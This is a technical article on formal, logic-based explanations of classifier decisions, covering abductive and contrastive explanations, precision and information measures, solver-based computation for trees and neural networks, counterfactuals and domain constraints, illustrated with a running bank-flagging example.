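# Formal explanations of classifiers: logical sufficiency, data distributions and interactive protocols

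## What counts as a formal explanation of a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a finite number of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Many classifiers, especially neural networks, have so many learned parameters that nobody can follow why a particular input ended up in a particular class. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to supply the reasons. Most of its methods identify the parts of an input that seem to have mattered. A formal explanation also identifies a few parts of the input, but it makes an exact claim about them that can be proved or refuted, for instance that these parts alone determine the decision, whatever the rest of the input looks like. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces the approach to two research teams who independently sought a rigorous alternative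 to the mostly informal methods of the time.

### Instances and partial inputs

An input consists of features, such as a customer's age or a pixel's brightness, and each feature takes a value from some set. The feature space is the set of all combinations of these values, and a classifier f assigns a class to each combination. The instance v is the input whose classification someone wants explained.

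A small example will serve throughout. A bank flags a customer for review if the customer is new and has an overdue payment, or if the customer is on a watchlist. Write x₁ = 1 for "new", x₂ = 1 for "overdue" and x₃ = 1 for "on the watchlist". The bank's classifier is then f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃, where f = 1 means "flag". With three yes/no features there are eight possible customers:

| New (x₁) | Overdue (x₂) | Watchlist (x₃) | Flagged (f) |
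|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The instance is a customer who is new, has nothing overdue and is not on the watchlist, so v = (1,0,0) and f(v) = 0. Why did the bank not flag this customer? Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) use the same function and instance in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, without the banking story. They also note that a table like this one is always possible in principle for a finite feature space, but soon becomes too large to write down.

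An explanation that names only some features keeps a partial input: the values z of the instance on a set of features S, with the rest left open. For S = {2,3}, the partial input is "not overdue, not on the watchlist". Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, have a convenient notation for this. They treat an input as a set of pairs, each a feature's number and its value, so that v = {(1,1), (2,0), (3,0)} and z = {(2,0), (3,0)}. The expression z ⊆ x then means that the input x contains the partial input z. (In their paper the word "feature" often means z itself. For images this is natural, since a patch of sky is a more useful unit than a pixel.)

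### What to assume about the missing features

A standard classifier cannot process a partial input. If the bank's system receives only "not on the watchlist", the rule shrinks to x₁ AND x₂, which has no value until the other two entries are supplied. A neural network for images has the same problem, because it expects a number for every pixel. In text, one can delete a word, and *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing "is" from "This movie is great". A language model will process the ungrammatical result, "This movie great", but as a different sentence rather than as the original with one word unknown.

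Real records can have missing values too. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) cites a production-line dataset from Bosch in which about 80% of the values are missing. Those gaps are part of the case to be explained, whereas a partial input is made by deliberately withholding values from a complete instance to find out how far the remaining values determine the decision. In both situations, one has to assume something about the missing values.

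The most cautious assumption is that a missing feature may take any value at all. A partial input z then explains the decision only if f returns the same class for every completion:

for every x in the feature space: if z ⊆ x, then f(x) = f(v).

"Not on the watchlist" fails this test because the bank flags a new customer who has an overdue payment but is not on the watchlist. "Not overdue and not on the watchlist" passes. An abductive explanation is a set of features that passes and contains no smaller set that passes. Its counterpart, a contrastive explanation, is a smallest set of features whose change can alter the decision.

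One objection is that some completions never occur. Suppose the bank sends its first bill only after a customer has stopped counting as new. Then nobody is both new and overdue, and the last two rows of the table describe customers who cannot exist. If we consider only completions that can occur, "not on the watchlist" is enough by itself, because the only counterexample is excluded. Marques-Silva gives the example of an animal classifier, for which one would want to exclude elephants with wings. Such constraints can shorten an explanation, but someone has to know and state them, and Marques-Silva adds that they are usually unknown.

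The remaining option is to weight the possible values of the missing features by how often they occur in the data. Suppose new customers are sometimes overdue, and 2% of customers off the watchlist are both new and overdue. Then 98% of customers off the watchlist are not flagged. The user picks a threshold δ for how high this proportion must be. The partial input "not on the watchlist" counts as an explanation at δ = 0.95 but not at δ = 0.99. A set of features that reaches the chosen threshold is called a relevant set, or probabilistic abductive explanation.

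So the same customer and the same rule yield different explanations because the claim covers a different range of inputs, even though f is unchanged. All of these notions can be expressed using the probability that f(x) = f(v) when x contains z. If the feature space is finite and every input has positive probability, a value of 1 means that the class is the same for every completion. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) writes the condition both as "for every input" and as "probability equal to 1", assuming for this purpose that the features are independent and all their values equally likely. If the distribution gives some inputs probability zero, a value of 1 covers only the inputs that can occur. A threshold below 1 also allows rare exceptions.

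What counts as an explanation then depends on the distribution, written D. For the bank's eight rows, one could estimate D by counting customers. For photographs or medical records, nobody knows D, so practitioners use substitutes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) catalogues several. Some methods fill in a fixed default value, such as a grey pixel, which checks only one completion. Some draw the missing features from their conditional distribution, meaning how they vary among inputs that share the values in z. Others draw them from the data without regard to z, which is much easier but can produce combinations that never occur, such as an elephant with wings.

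### Precision, entropy and information

Precision is the name for the probability just described:

precision(z; v) = P( f(x) = f(v) | z ⊆ x ), with x drawn from D.

The precision of a partial input is the fraction of inputs sharing it that have the same class as the instance. Suppose all eight kinds of customer are equally common. Four of them are not on the watchlist, and the bank does not flag three of those four, so the precision of "not on the watchlist" is 3/4.

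Entropy measures how uncertain the class is, without reference to any particular instance. If a share p of inputs belongs to one of two classes, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when the class is certain and 1 when both classes are equally likely. The information that a partial input carries is the drop in entropy that it brings about:

I = H(f(x)) − H(f(x) | z ⊆ x).

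Wäldchen and colleagues call this difference the mutual information between the class and the partial input. In the bank's table three of eight customers go unflagged, so the entropy before anyone knows anything is about 0.954 bits. The rest follows by counting rows:

| What stays fixed | Precision | Entropy left (bits) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/8 | 0.954 | 0 |
| new | 1/4 | 0.811 | 0.143 |
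| not overdue | 1/2 | 1 | −0.046 |
| not on the watchlist | 3/4 | 0.811 | 0.143 |
| not overdue, not on the watchlist | 1 | 0 | 0.954 |

"New" and "not on the watchlist" carry the same amount of information, even though their precisions are 1/4 and 3/4, because entropy does not depend on which class is more likely. Knowing that a customer is new is informative because it makes a flag more probable, but it poorly explains why this customer was not flagged. When precision reaches 1, however, no uncertainty remains and information is at its maximum.

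The entry is negative because learning that a customer has nothing overdue changes the probability from 3/8 to 1/2, which makes the outcome slightly less certain. Standard mutual information averages over all values of a feature and cannot be negative. Averaged over "overdue" and "not overdue", the payment record provides about 0.05 bits of information.

### What attribution methods leave open

The best-known explanation tools do not produce claims of this kind. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the instance and reports the coefficients as measures of importance. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For every set of features, it computes the average output of f with those features fixed at the instance's values. Each feature's score is a weighted average of how much this output changes when the feature is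 added to a set.

If all customers are equally likely, the exact Shapley values in the bank example are +0.08 for "new", −0.29 for "not overdue" and −0.42 for "not on the watchlist". They add up to −0.625, the difference between the output of f for this customer (0) and its average output over all customers (5/8). These scores are well defined, and the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of axioms, but the scores don't show which values would have sufficed for the decision. "Not on the watchlist" has the largest score in absolute value, yet that value alone does not determine the decision. "New" also gets a score, although the other two values determine the decision without it. In practice, SHAP only approximates the scores, and *Explaining by Removing* points out that its usual implementation draws missing features without regard to the remaining ones, whereas its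 definition conditions on them.

Anchors, another popular tool, comes closer, since it selects a set of features and aims for high precision. However, it relies on sampling, and Marques-Silva includes it with LIME and SHAP among the methods that offer no guarantee of rigour. His main complaint is that such methods can produce an explanation that fits both an approved and a declined loan application. Wäldchen and colleagues make the milder criticism that other explanation methods do not generally predict anything about the precision of the features they highlight. Several of these methods can also be deliberately manipulated. The scores can still help users find where to look, but users who want to know whether the highlighted features determine the class, or how often they go with it, need another method.

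### The model's output or the true class

So far every probability has been about f(x), the classifier's output. One can replace f(x) with the true class c(x) in each formula, and Wäldchen and colleagues define precision and information that way. We then learn whether a feature is informative about the input's true class, rather than why the model decided as it did.

The bank example shows how much the answers can differ. Let the true class be whether the customer turns out to be a fraudster, and suppose the watchlist is so out of date that the fraudsters are exactly the customers who are both new and overdue: c = x₁ AND x₂. Assume again that all eight rows are equally common. "Not overdue" now has precision 1 about the true class, because no such customer is a fraudster, but only 1/2 about the bank's decision. "Not on the watchlist" has precision 3/4 about the true class, but it carries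 zero information about that class because 3/4 of all customers are honest anyway. Still, no sufficient explanation of why the bank left this customer alone can omit the watchlist, because the bank uses it.

Logical explanations describe the model, f. A rejected applicant who wants to know what drove the decision needs this kind of explanation, even if the model is bad. In interactive classifiers, one party selects part of the input and another has to name the true class, c, from it.

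Researchers have also argued at length over a separate choice that can sound like the same one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) considers whether to fill in missing features for Shapley values conditionally on the remaining features or independently of them. Both options describe the output of f. Suppose the bank's records also include a postcode that the rule never uses but that is correlated with being on the watchlist. Filling in features independently gives the postcode no credit, which is true to the model, while filling them in conditionally gives it some because it helps predict a flag. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the independent version because they think the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, with risk management in mind, recommend the conditional version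 because the independent one tests the model at points that never occur in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* concludes that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application, which seems correct because the two versions answer different questions.

An auditor can deliberately close the gap between f and c by taking the classifier's own past decisions as the ground truth, as Wäldchen and colleagues suggest for hiring. Information about c is then information about the model's behaviour, and the auditor can check whether the selected features include race, sex or attributes closely correlated with them. The audit covers only the kinds of applicants who appear in those past decisions, not every conceivable applicant. It also has the postcode problem, because a feature can be correlated with a decision without having caused it. In the census data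 Wäldchen and colleagues use for an experiment, marital status is so closely tied to sex that it can serve as a proxy. The researchers leave it to society to judge whether a decision based on such a feature is discrimination.

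## What do abductive and contrastive explanations guarantee, and how are they computed?

Logical explanations depend only on the classifier f, so anyone who has the bank's rule can work out why it did not flag the customer v = (1,0,0) without seeing any customer data. Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced these explanations in 2018 for Bayesian network classifiers, which derive a class from a network of conditional probabilities. They named them after the prime implicants of logic, conditions that force a formula to be true and contain nothing superfluous. In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva reached the same idea through abduction, the search for a hypothesis from which an observation follows. They applied it to neural networks and called the result an abductive explanation, or AXp. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues gave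 the matching definition of a contrastive explanation, or CXp, and proved how the two are related.

### The two definitions

A weak AXp is a set S of features that passes the strictest of the earlier tests, which requires f(x) = f(v) for every x that agrees with v on S. It is an AXp if none of its proper subsets passes. The set of all features always passes, because only v agrees with v on every feature, so every instance has at least one AXp.

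A set S is a weak CXp if changing features in S, and no others, can change the class:

there is an x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside S, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

Such an x is a witness for S. A weak CXp is a CXp if none of its proper subsets is a weak CXp.

With three features there are only eight sets to try. For each one, fix some of the customer's values, leave the rest free, and look for a customer who fits and whom the bank would flag:

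| Features fixed | Features free | A flagged customer who fits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3 | (0,0,1) |
| 1 | 2, 3 | (1,1,0) |
| 2 | 1, 3 | (0,0,1) |
| 3 | 1, 2 | (1,1,0) |
| 1, 2 | 3 | (1,0,1) |
| 1, 3 | 2 | (1,1,0) |
| 2, 3 | 1 | none |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | none |

The weak AXps are the fixed sets in the last two rows, and {2,3} is the only minimal one. The weak CXps are the free sets in the first six rows, of which {2} and {3} are minimal. So the bank raised no flag on this customer because nothing was overdue and the customer was not on the watchlist, and a change to either fact would have triggered one.

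An AXp fixes each continuous feature it includes to one exact value, which can make the claim very narrow. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, gives an example of a small network with three inputs between 0 and 4. The instance (1,1,3) has the AXp {1,3}, so the class is guaranteed when x₁ is exactly 1 and x₃ is exactly 3. The class is also guaranteed when x₁ is between 1 and 4 and x₃ is between 3 and 4, and more generally whenever x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. These broader conditions are also logical explanations, and they give the reader more information about the network, but an arbitrary formula is harder to read than a list of features.

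### Why each kind determines the other

A second customer, w = (1,1,1), is new, has an overdue payment and is on the watchlist. The bank flags this customer for two separate reasons, so the AXps are {3} and {1,2}. Avoiding the flag requires removing both reasons, by changing the watchlist entry and either of the other two facts, so the CXps are {1,3} and {2,3}.

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element from each set. For every classifier and every instance, the AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa.

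To prove this, suppose a set S misses some CXp entirely. The witness for that CXp differs from v only on features outside S, so it agrees with v on S but has another class, and S is not a weak AXp. Conversely, if S is not a weak AXp, some input x agrees with v on S but has another class. The features on which x and v differ form a weak CXp outside S. Every weak CXp contains a CXp, so S misses a CXp. The weak AXps are therefore the hitting sets of the CXps, and the AXps are the minimal hitting sets. For the other direction of the duality, S fails to be a weak CXp exactly when the features outside S form a weak AXp, which happens exactly when they contain an AXp. S misses that AXp, so the weak CXps are the hitting sets of the AXps, and the CXps are the minimal ones.

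Ignatiev and colleagues obtained the result in 2020 by translating both notions into the theory of contradictory formulas, where Reiter had established the same duality in the 1980s while studying how to diagnose faulty systems. This let them use existing algorithms, including what they describe as the first way to enumerate AXps. One algorithm keeps a list of the CXps found so far and proposes a minimal set of features that contains at least one from each. If this set fixes the class, it is an AXp. Otherwise, there is a counterexample, which contains a CXp missing from the list.

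### Computing one explanation

Nobody can write out a table of all subsets for an image with hundreds of pixels. The standard method for finding a single AXp starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. At each step a solver searches for a counterexample, an input that agrees with the instance on the features still fixed but has a different class. For the customer v = (1,0,0), in the order 1, 2, 3, the steps are:

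1. Free feature 1 and keep "not overdue" and "not on the watchlist". The rule becomes (x₁ AND 0) OR 0, which is always 0. No counterexample exists, so feature 1 stays free.
2. Free feature 2 as well, and keep only "not on the watchlist". The customer (1,1,0) is a counterexample, so feature 2 goes back into the fixed set.
3. Free feature 3, keeping only "not overdue". The customer (1,0,1) is a counterexample, so feature 3 goes back too.

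The result is {2,3}, after three solver calls.

One call per feature is enough because if fixing a set of features guarantees the class, fixing any larger set that contains it does too. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) use this property in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* to simplify the definition of an AXp, so that one only has to check the subsets that lack a single feature rather than every proper subset. The algorithm also doesn't need to return to a feature it kept. If freeing feature 2 allowed a counterexample while other features were still fixed, that counterexample remains available after some of those features are freed.

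The customer v has only one AXp, so the deletion algorithm finds it in any order. For w = (1,1,1), the order 1, 2, 3 frees "new" and "overdue" and ends with {3}. The order 3, 1, 2 frees the watchlist entry first, after which neither remaining feature can be freed, and ends with {1,2}. Both answers are subset-minimal, since neither contains a redundant feature, but {3} is smaller. The algorithm guarantees a subset-minimal answer, but not a smallest one. Finding a smallest AXp may require considering many candidates. For example, a majority vote among 21 yes/no features, all of them "yes", has 352,716 AXps, one for each choice of 11 features.

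A user who sees only one AXp can easily draw the wrong conclusion. If the bank returns {3} for w, the customer might infer that being new had nothing to do with the decision, although "new" belongs to the other AXp. Huang and colleagues call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one AXp and necessary if it occurs in all of them. Testing necessity takes one call, which frees only that feature and looks for a counterexample. Relevance is harder to decide, even for some classifiers whose individual AXps are easy to compute, because in the worst case the feature may occur only in an AXp that is hard to find. An auditor checking for a sensitive feature such as race therefore needs a relevance test, because a single AXp without that feature doesn't show that it is irrelevant.

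### Easy and hard classifiers

The number of calls is modest, so the running time depends on how hard it is to search for one counterexample. In a decision tree, an input follows a path of tests to a leaf labelled with a class. A counterexample exists if any path to a different class is compatible with the fixed values, and checking all such paths takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

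Monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class, are easier still. The bank's rule is an example. To search for a flagged customer, one sets every free feature to 1 and evaluates f once. Huang and colleagues also list naive Bayes classifiers and certain logical circuits among the families for which the test takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

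Even decision trees, which people often call interpretable, need such explanations. Marques-Silva discusses a tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which one instance passes through five tests before reaching a leaf, although two of the five features are enough to determine its class. He cites evidence that the explanations such models provide can be arbitrarily redundant.

Explanations are hard to compute for neural networks and for random forests, in which many trees vote. Marques-Silva notes that even deciding whether some input receives a given class is NP-complete for these models, so the running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially in the worst case. He objects to calling such problems intractable, because SAT solvers, which search for true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, routinely handle formulas with millions of variables.

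Results for tree ensembles support him. In their 2026 work on counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues computed AXps for 3,755 predictions by boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small trees. The data came from 21 public tables with 7 to 60 features each, and each model had 50 trees per class. Every computation finished, with a median time of about a quarter of a second on a laptop and a mean of 1.5 seconds. The AXps contained nine features on average.

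### Exact explanations for small neural networks

For a neural network, the solver needs a description of every neuron. Most of this work assumes ReLU neurons, whose output is a = max(0, y), where y is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables have to be whole numbers. Given bounds l ≤ y ≤ u, one can describe the neuron with an on/off variable z that is either 0 or 1:

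a ≥ y, a ≥ 0, a ≤ u·z, a ≤ y − l·(1 − z).

These inequalities force a = y when z = 1 and a = 0 when z = 0. An SMT solver, which combines logical formulas with arithmetic, or a specialised neural-network verifier such as Marabou can do the same job. The problem is difficult because each on/off variable can double the number of cases.

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the 2019 method by trying a quick calculation before each solver call. The calculation passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. In the paper's example, two inputs feed the neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the scores of the two classes are the sum and the difference of those neurons' outputs. The instance is (0.7, 0.2), for which the first class wins by 1.4 to 0.4. To test whether the explanation needs x₂, the method keeps x₁ at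 0.7 and lets x₂ range over its whole domain, from 0.2 to 0.5. The two neurons' outputs then lie in [0.9, 1.2] and [0.2, 0.5], so the first score lies in [1.1, 1.7] and the second in [0.4, 1.0]. The lowest possible first score exceeds the highest possible second score, which proves without a solver that x₂ can be left out of the explanation.

The intervals are wider than they need to be. The first score is 1.4 throughout, because x₂ adds to one neuron exactly what it takes from the other, but interval arithmetic ignores this dependence. When the intervals overlap, the quick test is inconclusive and the solver has to decide. The bounds still help the solver, because tighter bounds on a neuron often determine whether it is on or off, which removes its variable z.

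The explanation is the same as before, with the same guarantee over the whole input range. For a network with six layers of 12 neurons each that classifies small images of digits, the total time for 180 explanations fell by 89%, from 3,505 to 376 seconds. For a network with eight neurons per layer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, 20 explanations took 2,513 seconds instead of 9,171, which is still about two minutes per image for a very small network. Nearly all of the remaining time went into the work around the solver, which itself ran for only 0.13 seconds. On several smaller networks, the extra work made the new method slower than the old one, and it took up to about twice as long.

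### Larger networks and weaker claims

For bigger networks, researchers usually restrict the inputs that the guarantee covers. A distance-restricted AXp replaces "for every x" with "for every x whose features all lie within ε of the instance's values". If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, a free pixel can become slightly lighter or darker, but a black pixel cannot become white. The guarantee therefore covers small changes to this image, but not what would happen if the free pixels showed something else.

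VERIX+ (Wu and colleagues, 2024) computes such explanations with Marabou and tests features in batches. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) try to improve on it in *FAME*. They point out that the order of freeing features strongly affects the explanation's size and the running time, and that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal. Their method frees many features at once without a fixed order.

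Freeing features in bulk is risky, as the flagged customer w = (1,1,1) shows. Freeing "new" alone is safe, and so is freeing the watchlist entry alone, but freeing both allows the unflagged customer (0,1,0). FAME avoids this by bounding the combined effect. For each rival class i, it computes a linear upper bound on that class's lead over the predicted class c. If A is the set of freed features, the bound has the form

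fᵢ(x) − f_c(x) ≤ bᵢ + Σⱼ∈A cᵢⱼ,

where bᵢ is a baseline and cᵢⱼ is the most that feature j can contribute. As long as the right-hand side is at most 0 for every rival class, no allowed change to A can alter the decision. FAME greedily adds the features that use up the least of this budget, recomputes tighter bounds and repeats, and finally tests the leftover features singly.

The experiments used MNIST and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, with ε = 0.05 and 0.01. For each dataset there was a fully connected network (FC) and a convolutional one (CNN). The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time, as Boumazouza and colleagues report them for both methods:

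| Network | VERIX+ | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225, 8.8 s | 224, 13.7 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 160, 56.7 s | 122, 5.6 s | 114, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 313, 56.2 s | 333, 5.3 s | 333, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338, 185.0 s | 322, 7.4 s | 322, 138.1 s |

FAME alone is faster on all four networks, and about 25 times faster on the last. Its explanations are smaller on three of them but larger on GTSRB-FC, so the paper's claim of consistently smaller explanations is a little too strong. The networks are also small. MNIST-FC, for example, has two hidden layers of ten neurons, or about 8,000 parameters, and classifies 94% of the digits correctly.

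On its own, FAME produces a sound explanation that may contain redundant features. If its bounds fail to prove that a feature is irrelevant, FAME keeps the feature, but the bounds never certify a false guarantee. Guaranteeing exact minimality requires a complete solver, which either finds a counterexample or proves that there is none. Running VERIX+ on FAME's output provides this guarantee. On MNIST-CNN, this step removed about nine more features and took 28 more seconds, while on the other networks it removed less than one feature on average. The minimal explanations that VERIX+ found by itself were larger than FAME's on three networks, because a subset-minimal explanation can be much larger than the smallest one.

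The exact methods fail beyond this scale. On ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers for recognising objects in 32×32 colour images, the exact pipeline consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME finished on every image that Boumazouza and colleagues processed. Its repeated bulk steps freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average and took 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The full pipeline's last step can only free more pixels, yet its average is lower, at 241, so the two averages probably cover different images. On either average, more than half of the pixels remain in the explanation, and the freed pixels may change by no more than 2/255 of the brightness scale, less than 1%.

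### From a possible change to a guaranteed one

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what would have led to a different decision, and a CXp gives only part of the answer. In the bank example, each feature has one alternative value, so the CXp {2} identifies the exact change needed. Income can take many values, so the CXp {income} means only that some other income would change the decision if everything else stayed the same. It does not specify which income, and the decision may revert if anything else about the applicant changes too.

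In 2026 Ignatiev and colleagues proposed conjunctive counterfactual explanations to close this gap. Such an explanation has three parts: a set G of features to change, a witness y that supplies their new values, and a support set T of features that have to stay as they are. Together they satisfy

for every x: if xᵢ = yᵢ for all i in G and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in T, then f(x) ≠ f(v).

All remaining features may take any value. For the bank's customer v, one explanation changes feature 2, with feature 1 as support, because a new customer with an overdue payment is flagged whether or not they are on the watchlist. Another changes feature 3 and needs no support, because anyone on the watchlist is flagged.

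The minimal sets of features to change are exactly the CXps. One direction holds because, for any CXp, we can put all the other features into the support, and the condition then covers only the witness. The new guarantee therefore comes entirely from the values in y and from making the support smaller.

To do that, the algorithm first finds a CXp with a witness y and then computes an AXp for y. This AXp always contains the changed features, so the algorithm only has to test the others. Suppose a set of features fixes y's class but leaves out a changed feature. Copying y's values on that set into v would give an input that has y's class but differs from v on only some of the CXp's features, which is impossible because a CXp is minimal. The unchanged features in the AXp form the support.

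The philosophers Stalnaker and Lewis give a more demanding account of counterfactuals, in which "if A were true, B would be true" holds when, among the situations where A is true, B is true in all those closest to the actual one. Applying this to a classifier means listing every input with a different class that changes as few features as possible. For the boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues found that this listing reached a five-minute limit in 428 of 3,755 cases, and one completed list contained 17,697 inputs. They could compute their own explanations in every case, in two seconds on average.

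They also compared the method with DiCE, Growing Spheres and a method by Wachter and colleagues, three popular tools that each return a single altered input. Conjunctive explanations changed no more features than these tools in 80% to 100% of the paired cases, depending on the tool and the model. The typical explanation changed one feature. The researchers warn against reading these results as a ranking, since Wachter's method minimises a different kind of distance and DiCE was faster on the tree models.

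How much the guarantee adds depends heavily on the classifier. For the boosted trees, 58% of features were free on average, so the guaranteed decision held for a wide range of inputs. For neural networks with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, only 17% were free, and 22% of explanations covered only the witness itself. Choosing a witness further from the decision boundary raised the share of free features to 22% and cut the share of single-witness explanations to 12%. A single-witness explanation gives an applicant no more assurance than an ordinary altered input that someone has checked against the model.

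### The price of covering every input

The main objection to logical explanations is that requiring them to hold for every x is too strict. On the same 3,755 instances, AXps contained nine features on average for boosted trees and nearly 20 for the small neural networks. A list of 20 conditions can be correct without helping a loan applicant understand the decision.

Explanations are long partly because the algorithms consider unrealistic inputs. The deletion algorithm keeps a feature as soon as one counterexample exists, even an impossible one, such as a new customer with an overdue payment at a bank that never bills new customers. The problem is much worse for images, since almost every combination of pixel values looks like noise. Kolárik and colleagues confine each feature to a finite interval because, they note, a neural network behaves unpredictably far outside the range of its training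 data. But even when every pixel stays within its normal range, most combinations resemble nothing the network was trained on, so an explanation may be long because of how the network reacts to noise. Restricting the inputs to a small distance from the input being explained avoids most of these cases, but the explanation then guarantees nothing about larger changes.

Defenders of AXps can reply that any weaker guarantee requires someone to state which inputs can occur, or how often. The definition of an AXp mentions only the classifier, the instance and the values each feature may take, so an unrepresentative sample cannot make it wrong. Marques-Silva is concerned with uses such as credit decisions, law enforcement and safety-critical systems, where a rare input can lead to serious harm. Suppose the bank starts to bill customers in their first week, so that some new customers have overdue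 payments. "Not on the watchlist" then no longer guarantees the prediction, but "not overdue and not on the watchlist" still does. Whether the extra condition is worth including depends on how sure the bank is that its billing will never change.

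## What changes when inputs that cannot occur are left out?

Suppose the bank starts putting every customer with an overdue payment on the watchlist. No customer can then be overdue but not on the list, so two of the eight rows in the table, (0,1,0) and (1,1,0), can be left out. Using this fact requires knowing the classifier and which combinations are possible among customers, but not how common those combinations are.

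Write C(x) for the statement that x satisfies all such constraints. A set S is a weak AXp under constraints if

for every x: if C(x) holds and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v),

and it is an AXp under constraints if no proper subset passes the same test. For a CXp, the witness now has to satisfy C as well. Cooper and Amgoud, in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (2023), credit this definition to earlier work by Cooper and Marques-Silva and by Gorji and Rubin, whose 2022 paper deals with sufficient reasons in the presence of domain constraints.

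In the six remaining rows, the bank flags exactly the customers on the watchlist. For the customer v = (1,0,0), "not on the watchlist" is therefore enough to guarantee no flag, and the only AXp shrinks from {2,3} to {3}. The only CXp is now {3}. Before the new rule, {2} was also a CXp because the bank would have flagged (1,1,0), but that customer is now impossible. Falling behind on a payment still leads to a flag, but it also changes the watchlist entry, and that change alone would be enough for the flag.

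The deletion algorithm changes only in that the solver must look for counterexamples that satisfy C. It still makes one call per feature, but each call may be harder. In a decision tree without constraints, for example, the solver only has to find a path to another class that is compatible with the fixed values. With constraints, it must also determine whether any possible input follows that path, which can be hard when the constraints are complicated.

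### Shorter reasons, longer changes

Leaving out inputs can only remove counterexamples, so every ordinary AXp contains an AXp under constraints. Any witness for a CXp among the remaining inputs was already a witness before the others were left out, so every CXp under constraints contains an ordinary CXp and may be larger. Suppose the bank goes further and puts only overdue customers on the watchlist, so that "overdue" and "on the watchlist" always go together. For v, either "not overdue" or "not on the watchlist" is then sufficient alone, so the AXps are {2} and {3}. The only CXp is {2,3}, since neither fact can change without the other. The longer CXp is more useful to a customer because it describes a change that could happen.

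Constraints can also add features that the classifier ignores to an explanation. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, the classifier reads only feature 1 and returns class 1 when x₁ = 0. The constraint rules out inputs with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so every allowed input with x₂ = 0 also has x₁ = 0 and is assigned class 1. The set {2} is therefore an AXp, even though changing x₂ never affects the output. This cannot happen without constraints, because the deletion algorithm can always free a feature that the classifier ignores.

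Conversely, leaving out impossible inputs can hide a feature that the classifier uses. If a record contains "husband", an explanation may omit "male" even where the classifier uses it, because "husband" implies "male". An auditor looking for a sensitive feature should therefore compute the unconstrained explanations too.

### Choosing between explanations by coverage

Under the first rule, every overdue customer is on the watchlist, but others may be on it too. The AXps of the second customer, w = (1,1,1), are now {2} and {3}, since being overdue guarantees a flag and so does being on the watchlist. The AXp {2} adds little, because being overdue guarantees a flag only by implying that the customer is on the watchlist.

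Cooper and Amgoud remove such explanations by comparing their coverage, which is the set of possible inputs that contain the partial input. "On the watchlist" covers four kinds of customer. "Overdue" covers only two of those four, so Cooper and Amgoud discard it. A coverage-based explanation guarantees the class on every possible input it covers, and no other explanation covers all of those inputs and more.

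Sometimes several explanations have identical coverage, as "not overdue" and "not on the watchlist" do when the two facts always go together. Cooper and Amgoud therefore add a minimal version, which excludes redundant features, and a preferred version, which keeps one explanation from each group with equal coverage. The bank's two customers show how the types differ:

| Type of explanation | w, if every overdue customer is listed | v, if exactly the overdue customers are listed |
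|---|---|---|
| AXp, all inputs | {3} and {1,2} | {2,3} |
| AXp under constraints | {2} and {3} | {2} and {3} |
| Coverage-based | {3} | {2}, {3} and {2,3} |
| Minimal coverage-based | {3} | {2} and {3} |
| Preferred coverage-based | {3} | {2} or {3} |

Comparing coverage can greatly reduce the number of explanations. Suppose a classifier reads a single feature, which is "yes" exactly when at least 10 of 20 other features are "yes". If all 21 are "yes", the feature that the classifier reads is an AXp under constraints, but so is any set of 10 of the other 20, which adds 184,756 more. Only the first remains after the comparison of coverage. But when two explanations cover the same inputs, coverage cannot show which of them names the features that the classifier uses, and the preferred version may keep the one that doesn't.

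Comparing coverage also takes a lot of computation. A solver can check an ordinary explanation by searching for one counterexample, but to check a coverage-based explanation it has to consider every rival and determine whether any inputs rule that rival out. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this test is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which most researchers believe makes it harder than the problems SAT solvers handle directly. Their algorithm starts with any valid explanation and repeatedly replaces it with one of wider coverage until none exists, which takes at most as many rounds as there are features.

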